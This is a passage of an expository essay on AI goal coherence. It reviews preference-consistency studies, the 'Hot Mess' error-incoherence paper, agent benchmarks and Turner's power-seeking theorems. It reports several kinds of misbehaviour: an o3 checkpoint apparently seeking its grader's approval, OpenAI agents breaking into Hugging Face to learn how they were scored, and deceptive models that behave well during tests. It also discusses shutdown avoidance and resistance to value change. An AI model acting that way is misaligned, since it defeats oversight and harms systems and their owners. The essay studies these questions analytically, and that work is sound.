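where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a kayak, a horse and a New York apartment have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the model should choose the horse over the kayak with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the apartment over the horse equally often. It should choose the apartment over the kayak with probability Φ(2), or 98%. If the researchers had asked only about the first two pairs, the third figure would be a real prediction, and a model whose preferences ran in a circle would refute it.

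Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, the program asks about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that it has seldom compared and whose estimated utilities are close.

### Fewer circles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, all from 2024 or earlier. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in larger models. "Larger" is used loosely here, because many of the comparisons rank models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

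The researchers then trained simple probes, like those in the Sokoban study, to read an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted function. This is some evidence that the network represents how good an outcome is, although a probe cannot show that the network uses this information when it chooses. GPT-4o's rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, or put long passages of software code before the questions.

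Finding few cycles in a model's preferences is less impressive when the outcomes differ greatly in value, because it is easy to rank a fall in poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike.

### Seven rungs on a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used much smaller differences. They took statements from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property, to form a seven-rung ladder. On a ladder about a recession, for example, the bottom rung would describe the deepest recession and the top rung the mildest, with the original statement in the middle. People reviewed the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the rungs were in a clear order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed every check.

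The test then paired each rung with the same 30 comparison statements. The model chose between the two items in each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and the rung's win rate is the share of those choices that went to the rung. Each ladder has a curve of seven win rates for each comparison statement, which gives 3,000 curves per model across all the ladders.

If a model prefers the fifth rung to the fourth, the fifth should do at least as well against any third option. A curve therefore passes only if it never falls from one rung to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give these two examples:

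- Passes: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90
- Fails: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90

The second curve fails because of the tiny dip at the fifth rung. (With 20 answers per pairing, the smallest dip that can actually occur is 0.05, or one answer.)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the following shares of curves passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
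| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models are, and that reasoning matters more than size. Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, did better with reasoning than GPT-5.4 Standard did without it, and Mini beat Standard in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. But turning reasoning on lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

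Each curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, so these pass rates understate how often the models get individual steps right. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 74% of its curves (0.95⁶). By the same rough arithmetic, even Nano's 25.3% corresponds to about 80% of steps right. Looser measures are more favourable. On average, the closest curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. A rung's position also helped a simple statistical model predict choices that the researchers had held back.

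In another respect the test is lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. This is often fair, since a model may reasonably rank every rung of one ladder below a cure for a terminal illness. But a model can also raise its score by giving steadier answers, without becoming more responsive to the property that varies. The curves for Opus 4.6, the top scorer, were unusually flat. Reasoning raised the pass rates of the three GPT-5.4 models, but the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend fell in all three, from 86% to 77% for Nano. A model with a preferential gap would also tend to produce a flat stretch, so the test neither counts gaps as incoherence nor reveals them.

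The models could usually order the rungs correctly, so the failures need another explanation. When Ajayi and colleagues showed them two rungs of the same ladder side by side, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 Standard did so 99% of the time. Perhaps the better of two nearly identical sentences is easy to spot, while comparing a recession with an unrelated event takes a rougher judgement that small changes in wording can sway.

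Ajayi and colleagues also found that pass rates were much higher on ladders about life and species than on ladders about personal freedom or religion. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the final set had only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a model can have a stable ranking of very different outcomes and still be unreliable about small improvements. A utility function fitted to its answers would then predict that it prefers less poverty to a kayak, but might fail to predict whether a slightly better offer would change its choice, and money pumps depend on small differences like that.

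### Gambles

Ranking outcomes that are sure to happen requires only completeness and transitivity, so testing the rest of utility theory requires gambles. Mazeika and colleagues included gambles among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the expected utility of its possible results. The two figures were closer in larger models. The same trend appeared when the prompt did not state the probabilities, as with the outcome "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", whose utility should equal the expected utility across the possible winners.

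A related test used 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states that lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. For example, working hard raises the chance of a promotion. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a state that leads to the good outcome 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. Larger models' values fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. So the models seem to value some states as means to others, at least where the connection is familiar.

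Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern directly. Models without reasoning often broke them, and models that reasoned first complied more often, across several model families. They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 or a 10% chance of $100, it nearly always took the option with the higher average payout, even if the margin was small. People typically give up some of the average payout for certainty, so in this respect the model was closer to the economists' ideal.

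In other tests, the model's choices were further from utility theory. It strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a chance with unknown odds. It needed less compensation for a long delay than for a short one, although a larger version of the model did not. It would also sell an object for less than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of the usual human pattern. An agent that sells a mug for $4 and buys it back for $6 loses $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have taught the model not to bargain hard.

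The prompt could also change the model's attitude to risk. When it described even mild fear, the model stopped gambling altogether, and when it described anger, the model more often took gambles worth less on average than the sure sum. The model may have been playing the part the prompt gave it. Even so, a utility function fitted to its choices under one prompt would poorly predict its choices under another, whereas the ideal agent has the same utility function in every situation.

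### Contracts that can lose money

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. Within the experiment, a contract paid the model $1 if its code worked and cost it $1 if the code failed. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined each contract. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

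An expected utility maximiser in this position has a threshold. It accepts if its chance of success is above a certain level, which may depend on how much money it has already made. The models kept to such thresholds in nearly all their decisions. At the threshold an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so for current profit w and threshold p,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

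This equation yields a utility function. For example, if u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1, and a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0. This makes u(−1) about −2.33, so losing a dollar lowers utility by more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. Every model's utility function rose with profit and showed risk aversion.

The models nevertheless made poor decisions because they overestimated their chances of success. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident however often it failed, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved mainly by taking fewer risks. It learned to decline about half of the contracts and began to make money, but it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

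This is some of the closest agreement with expected utility theory in any of these experiments, but the model's goal came from the prompt, which told it to maximise profit. The prompt also told the model to decline whenever it was not confident, which may account for some of the aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues scored each threshold on the same decisions they had used to choose it, so the fit looks somewhat better than it would on new decisions. The experiment shows that a language model can pursue an assigned goal fairly consistently over nine decisions, but not what the model would pursue without one.

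### What a pass proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences over every possible gamble, and no experiment can test them all. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends theorems from economics that apply to a finite set of choices. One of these, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, concerns a shopper with a budget.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four pears. It could have bought four apples and two pears for $8. The next day the prices are reversed, and the model buys four apples and two pears for $10, although yesterday's basket would now cost only $8. Each day it chose one basket when the other was $2 cheaper. If it always prefers more fruit, no utility function can explain both choices. Afriat's theorem shows that if a set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a longer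 chain of purchases, some utility function that rises with the quantities explains all of them.

If a model passes such a test, no further test of the same data could show that it was irrational by this standard, as Andrews points out. But many different utility functions will usually fit the same purchases, and the result does not show that the network contains any of them. The next purchase could still produce a contradiction. The test is also easy to pass if the choices are few or simple. In a 2023 study that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on an index of this kind of consistency, higher than human subjects, but each decision involved only two goods.

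Other work measures how closely a model follows the theory rather than whether it passes a test. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and α measures how strongly the choice depends on it. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent picks the better one 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when α is 10, and more than 99% when α is 50.

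In simulations of uncertain choices, Helzner's method recovered α accurately but revealed little about the agent's beliefs and utilities. An agent may take a bet because it thinks a modest prize is likely or because it greatly values an unlikely one, and its choices may look much the same either way. It can therefore be much easier to establish that an agent acts like a utility maximiser than to identify the beliefs and utilities behind its choices.

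Consistency also places almost no limit on what a model's goals are. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and values. Mazeika and colleagues found disturbing values in GPT-4o. They fitted a curve to its answers about saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked about it directly. A more consistent GPT-4o might just act on the preference more reliably.

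### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using the theorems to train models as well as test them. A program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers, measure how badly they contradict one another, and penalise the model in proportion. In the fruit example, the contradiction disappears if one ignores any basket that costs more than 80% of what the model spent, so the penalty is 0.2. For probabilities, the penalty could be the size of a guaranteed loss. If a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and one worth $1 if it does not. It then pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

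The method needs no human judgements about which answers are right, and a computer can easily produce the problems. It could also present one problem in several wordings and penalise any difference between the answers, which might help with the kind of failure the ladders exposed. Andrews would hold the model's role fixed within each batch of problems, because a cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist can reasonably make different investments.

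Several studies that Andrews reviews have made models' probabilities more consistent through training. In one, reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions even though the reward did not measure consistency. This fits the weaker version of the money-pump argument, that pressure for good results can also push a system towards coherence. The effect may be stronger for probabilities than for preferences, however, because contradictory forecasts cannot all be accurate, while a model's taste in fruit has no external standard to meet.

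A consistency penalty could also remove gaps in an agent's preferences that people want to keep. An agent that cannot rank the two baskets of fruit might buy one on the first day and the other on the second without being confused, because an extra $2 need not settle a choice between things it cannot compare. Afriat's test counts these purchases as a contradiction. Thornley's proposal for shutdown depends on these gaps, and training against every violation would tend to close them.

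### From stated choices to actions

Almost all of this evidence consists of answers to questions. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a better test than asking the model to choose between two given options, but the model still only has to name an option in a hypothetical situation.

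The researchers also retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match its forced choices to those of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it chose the option with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. The new preferences therefore carried over somewhat into its open-ended answers, but the connection was already weak for a model of this size.

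In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' stated probabilities explain their decisions. In the contract experiment, a model gave its confidence and its decision in the same reply, so it could easily make them match. Yamin and colleagues instead asked for the two in separate conversations. In one, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In the other, it saw the same evidence and had to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

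Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one of them. If, across such cases, the diagnosed patients are ill more often than the undiagnosed ones, the model's decisions must draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. This reasoning holds however the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, provided the weights are the same for every patient. If the weights could vary, any pattern of decisions would be compatible with any stated belief.

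Yamin and colleagues tested four set-ups (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations of set-up and task, the decisions contained information about the patient that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5 or 6% for the others. As the stated probability rose, the decisions usually shifted in a consistent direction, and only one combination clearly violated this. The models' stated beliefs are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their decisions, and more useful for the stronger models. Even a perfect score would not rule out deception, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report.

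The difference between a model's stated preferences and its actions matters most when those preferences concern its own future. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank futures with more drastic reversals lower. The researchers note that this does not show that today's models actively resist changes to their values. A model that had learned to seek high scores from its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint seems to have done, might rank such a future near the bottom and still accept retraining if doing so earned a high score.

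## Language-model agents: consistent goals or scattered errors

Preference tests record a model's answers to questions. An agent also acts, sometimes for hours, and its failures are evidence about whether it has a goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way on every attempt, because the goal would favour the same actions each time. If the agent has no settled goal, its failures should vary between attempts. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that as systems become more intelligent, they look less as if they have a settled goal. He called this the hot mess theory. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests it on language models. Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, is a co-author.

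### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely repeated attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias.

On programming tasks, an attempt scores 1 for each test its code passes and 0 for each test it fails. If the model passes a certain test in a share p of its attempts, then for that test

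bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and error = 1 − p.

Suppose two models attempt a task with four tests. The first always passes the same three tests and fails the fourth. Its average error is 0.25, all of it squared bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The second passes each test in 75% of its attempts. Its average error is also 0.25, but 0.0625 of this is squared bias and 0.1875 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 75%. A user can often get rid of the second model's bugs by asking again, but the first model will produce the same bug every time.

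For a single test, variance divided by error equals p, the probability that the model passes. A model that passes a test 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 99% on that test, even though it rarely fails, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt. They also asked the frontier models to give a probability for each option, so that the answers could show uncertainty instead of being forced guesses. The formulas for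 these questions differ from those for programming, but they split the error into the same two parts.

For longer tasks, the researchers used SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix real bugs in published software. They also asked the models about self-preservation and accepting changes to their training objectives. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

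They then sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, or by the number of actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. On the science questions and the programming tasks, the groups with longer reasoning or more actions had higher error-incoherence. The safety questions gave noisier results, and for the multiple-choice versions the paper plots only the question sets with a noticeable trend.

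Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, splitting each question's attempts at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

By contrast, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence further. For o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 0.06 and variance is 0.18, averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 75% to 50%. However, an agent cannot use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

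### Size, and a network that imitates an optimiser

The effect of model size depended on the experiment. On the easier MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both groups, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more error-incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

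A further experiment comes closer to the ideal agent, because it used networks trained to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser was a simple program that walks in steps of fixed length towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 of these walks and trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then made its own walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Every walk had the same goal, so the researchers could check separately whether a network headed for the right place and how reliably it got there.

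Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. For example, suppose there is one variable, the bottom is at 0, and two walks by a small network end at 3 and 5. Their average is 4, so squared bias is 16, variance is 1, and error-incoherence is about 6%. If a larger network's walks end at 0 and 1, squared bias and variance are both 0.25. The error has dropped from 17 to 0.5, but error-incoherence has risen to 50%. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

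One critic objected that the small networks missed the bottom because they were weak, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a lack of ability can itself cause a steady tendency, and asked whether the critic meant intention. The critic seems to be right about goals, because every network learned from a program that was heading for the correct place and so had no rival goal to learn.

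The paper also reports a small survey from 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. To judge coherence, the raters had to consider both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself, and critics pointed out that these need not go together. A large company, unlike a thermostat, has many aims, but it may still pursue them without undermining itself.

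Critics said the paper's abstract overstated the link between size and incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings showed a clear positive relationship. But those two were the survey and the imitation optimiser, and the results for actual language models are mixed. His more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent, fits the evidence better.

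### Is this the incoherence that matters?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Many readers objected to the word "incoherent". In arguments about AI goals, it usually describes an agent whose preferences conflict or whose actions work against one another, whereas error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of 0, while a superhuman system that almost never fails could score close to 1 if its few failures all differed. Random variation can also be part of a good strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

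One of the authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team also revised its summary to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but still thought the measure relevant to safety. He argued that if a powerful model's bias is tiny, any bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent between copies or over time, which would be much better. A model that secretly pursued its own ends would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. He also said he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

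A system that plans very well and has a fixed wrong goal would probably not fail in a different way each time, so scattered failures are some evidence that today's models are not such systems. But they are only weak evidence against a deceptive system, which might behave well throughout the tests. Its hidden goal would then add nothing to its measured error, and its ordinary mistakes could be as scattered as any other model's.

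Critics also objected to the paper's theoretical argument that systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all systems that change over time. They replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work hard to get any interesting property, including optimisation of a fixed objective. The critics also argued that AI companies are already working hard on this, because they want agents that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are working to reduce total error and make no real effort to control how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

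Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they expect it to dominate where the objective is poor, because more capable models will pursue that objective more accurately. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking. A model that reliably seeks its grader's approval, as the late o3 checkpoint seems to, would show this second kind of bias.

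### Length, difficulty and forgotten instructions

Another objection is that hard questions may lead a model both to reason for longer and to make more varied mistakes, in which case the longer reasoning would not be the cause of the variety. The result does not follow from arithmetic alone, though some critics thought it was trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes. If a model passed every test in a set with the same probability p, error-incoherence would equal p, and harder tests would lower both.

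Comparing attempts at the same question removes some of the effect of difficulty, but perhaps not all of it. A question may have only one or two answers that a short argument can support, but several that a long one can. Long attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The experiment with reasoning budgets came closest to changing length directly, and error-incoherence usually fell slightly when the budget was raised. This suggests that the scatter comes less from length than from whatever makes a model's reasoning run long on a particular attempt, such as an early wrong turn. Sohl-Dickstein calls the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust", which seems fair as a description of the correlation but doesn't establish its cause.

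A third criticism is that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may read an important instruction early on and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for information that one command would have revealed. Or it may know everything relevant and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation. The critic suggested separating these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then offering the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, and seeing which failures remain. He expected forgotten instructions to account for most of the scatter in long tasks, but he had not run the test. If he is right, much of what the paper measures is a memory problem and has little to do with goals. The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain why errors scatter, and leaves more complex kinds of incoherence to later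 work.

### Finishing long projects

Agents became much better at long tasks while researchers argued about how they fail. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

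| Date | Best agent reported | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The second score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Between the two scores, Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% in July 2026, so more than half of the rise came in about four months.

These projects are still easier in some ways than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

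To complete a long project, an agent has to avoid or repair mistakes throughout. Suppose a project takes 200 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the result if left unrepaired. An agent that repairs none of these mistakes succeeds about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, its chance of success rises to about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). To notice a mistake, it has to compare its work with what the client asked for, perhaps hundreds of steps after reading the brief. So it needs an aim that stays fixed and keeps affecting its actions until the project ends.

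The failures from 2025 fit this account. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of them to agents that could not check and correct their own work. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, including some videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 15% were inconsistent, such as a set of drawings in which a house looked different from one view to the next.

The agent's aim could come from the client's brief, though, rather than from a utility function stored in the network. The brief remains in the text the model receives, or in a file it can reopen, so the agent may need only a general skill at comparing work with instructions. Each new client's brief replaces the last. Human freelancers also work towards whatever the current client wants, but they usually have lasting aims of their own, such as earning a living. An agent does not need lasting aims to succeed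 on the index.

The rising scores also don't contradict the *Hot Mess* results. The published score of 41.3% is compatible with different levels of error-incoherence. If the agent had the same 41.3% chance of completing every project, its error-incoherence would also be 41.3%, by the formula for a single test. If it always completed the same 41.3% of projects and always failed the rest, its error-incoherence would be 0.

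### One run and many runs

An agent can pursue a goal within one run without having the same goal in every run. For example, it might pick one of several shortcuts at random at the start of each attempt and then follow it skilfully to the end. Its failures would vary from run to run, so its error-incoherence could be high, yet each run would look purposeful. An agent could also fail in the same way every time without having a wrong goal, because it misreads the same word in its instructions.

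Some defenders of the paper argue that the first agent would be unstable, because if it chose its goal at random today, it might choose a different one tomorrow and undo its own work. That would be a problem for an agent with no memory, but a language-model agent writes down its plan, which becomes part of the input for its next step. An arbitrary choice in the first few lines can therefore guide the rest of the run, though it is lost when the run ends.

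Within a run, an agent may pursue a goal other than the one its user assigned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to learn how they were scored. Their behaviour was purposive in the ordinary sense, because they took difficult steps to serve a further end. They did not need complete preferences, unlimited computation or a utility function that covered every outcome to do this. A system that falls well short of the ideal maximiser can still pursue an unwanted goal competently enough to do serious damage.

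It is less clear whether those agents had a lasting goal. Many of them shared the same motive, which suggests a common tendency from training and would fit the experiments on reward-seeking. But they were also in similar situations and could influence one another. An interest in scoring might arise whenever a model is being evaluated and be absent when it helps someone plan a holiday.

The distinction affects which predictions about AI carry over from the ideal agent. An agent that behaved well through months of testing so that it could act on its real aims later would need those aims to persist between runs, in its weights or in some lasting memory. So would separate copies of a model working towards one end without communicating. Breaking into a company's computers can take only one run, so it does not require a lasting goal. To look for such a goal, researchers would need to vary the assigned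 task, the setting and the wording, and check whether the same unassigned aim keeps appearing. Error-incoherence measures repeated attempts at a single task, so it cannot establish whether an agent has a lasting goal.

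## Pac-Man and the power-seeking theorems

Even when it is hard to tell what goal a system has, or whether it has one, researchers can ask which actions would serve most possible goals. It seems that an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants to photograph birds would both do better if nobody switched them off. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for this pattern. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors set out to prove it, first for ideal agents in toy worlds and later for a much wider class of decision-makers.

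### The waiting game

Turner introduces the idea with a small game. The agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then have a chocolate bar or hug a friend. All three are final states, so the agent stays in whichever one it picks and receives that state's reward at every later step.

Nobody has told us the agent's reward function, so suppose that each state gets a random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let c be the reward for candy, w the reward for waiting, and m the higher of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. Taking the candy brings c at every step. Waiting brings w once and m at every step after that. With a discount of γ, waiting is better if

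(1 − γ)w + γm > c.

An agent with γ near 0 compares only w and c, so waiting is optimal for half of reward functions. An agent with γ near 1 compares m and c. The agent must wait to reach two of the three final states, and each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. For values of γ in between, waiting is optimal for a share of 1/2 + γ/6, or 65% at γ = 0.9.

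The patient agents wait because the outcome they value most is more likely to be reachable that way. The reward for waiting itself hardly affects their choice.

### Power as average success

In everyday speech, money and good health give people power because they help with many different aims. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into a definition. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

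POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the best return available from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In the waiting game, an agent with the candy has no choices left, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single random reward. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent that has waited can take the better of two rewards, so its power is 2/3. A patient agent at the start can choose among all three final states, so its power is 3/4.

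An action is power-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Waiting is therefore power-seeking compared with taking the candy. But an agent that waits and then takes the chocolate lowers its power from 2/3 to 1/2 to get what it wants, as people do when they spend money. So optimal agents don't always accumulate power, and the most one can hope to prove is that in certain kinds of choices, the option with more power is usually the better one.

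The definition also assumes that the agent plays perfectly. Some choice of numbers wins the lottery, so by this definition a buyer who is free to pick those numbers has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer another version based on the best policy the agent knows, which gives a more sensible answer.

### Counting by swapping

The two-thirds result depends on picking rewards uniformly at random. If only candy ever carried a reward, taking the candy would always be optimal. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by taking any reward function and listing every way of assigning the same numbers to different states. They call this list the function's orbit, and they count how many reward functions in it make each action optimal.

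If a patient agent's reward function favours candy, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives a function that favours waiting. No two candy-favouring functions turn into the same waiting-favouring one, so an orbit can never contain more functions that favour candy than functions that favour waiting.

The main theorem generalises this argument. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world, each of which the agent can reach only by taking that action. Suppose also that the part behind the first action contains a copy of the part behind the second, so that one can match every route through the second part with a route through the first by swapping the labels of pairs of states. Then in every orbit, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. If the first action also allows an extra route that some reward function would make uniquely best,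 then in some orbits it is optimal for strictly more. Under similar conditions, the first action also tends to lead to more power.

This holds at every discount rate, but exact copies are rare. A second version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the routes need not match. Turner and colleagues show that such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes if the larger contains a copy of the smaller.

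The shutdown result assumes that the toy world contains a single "off" state that the agent can never leave. In each orbit, at least as many reward functions favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. If the agent could instead stay in any of nine other states, and all ten have different rewards, the "off" state is best for only a tenth of the reward functions in the orbit.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player guides a character through a maze, eating pellets while ghosts give chase. Turner and colleagues consider a moment when a ghost is just to the character's left. Moving left ends the game at once, while the other directions can lead to thousands of different final screens. They keep the rules of the game but drop its usual score, and prove that average-reward maximisers tend not to move left. Most of the reward functions they consider have nothing to do with pellets.

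The shutdown result depends on the agent being unable to leave the "off" state. A robot that maximises average reward will also tend not to stay on one particular floor tile forever, but it may cross that tile many times.

Turner and colleagues assume that the world is finite, that the agent can see its complete state, and that the agent acts optimally. They acknowledge that irregular randomness in the world can break the symmetry, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not prove this.

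### When the powerful move is a detour

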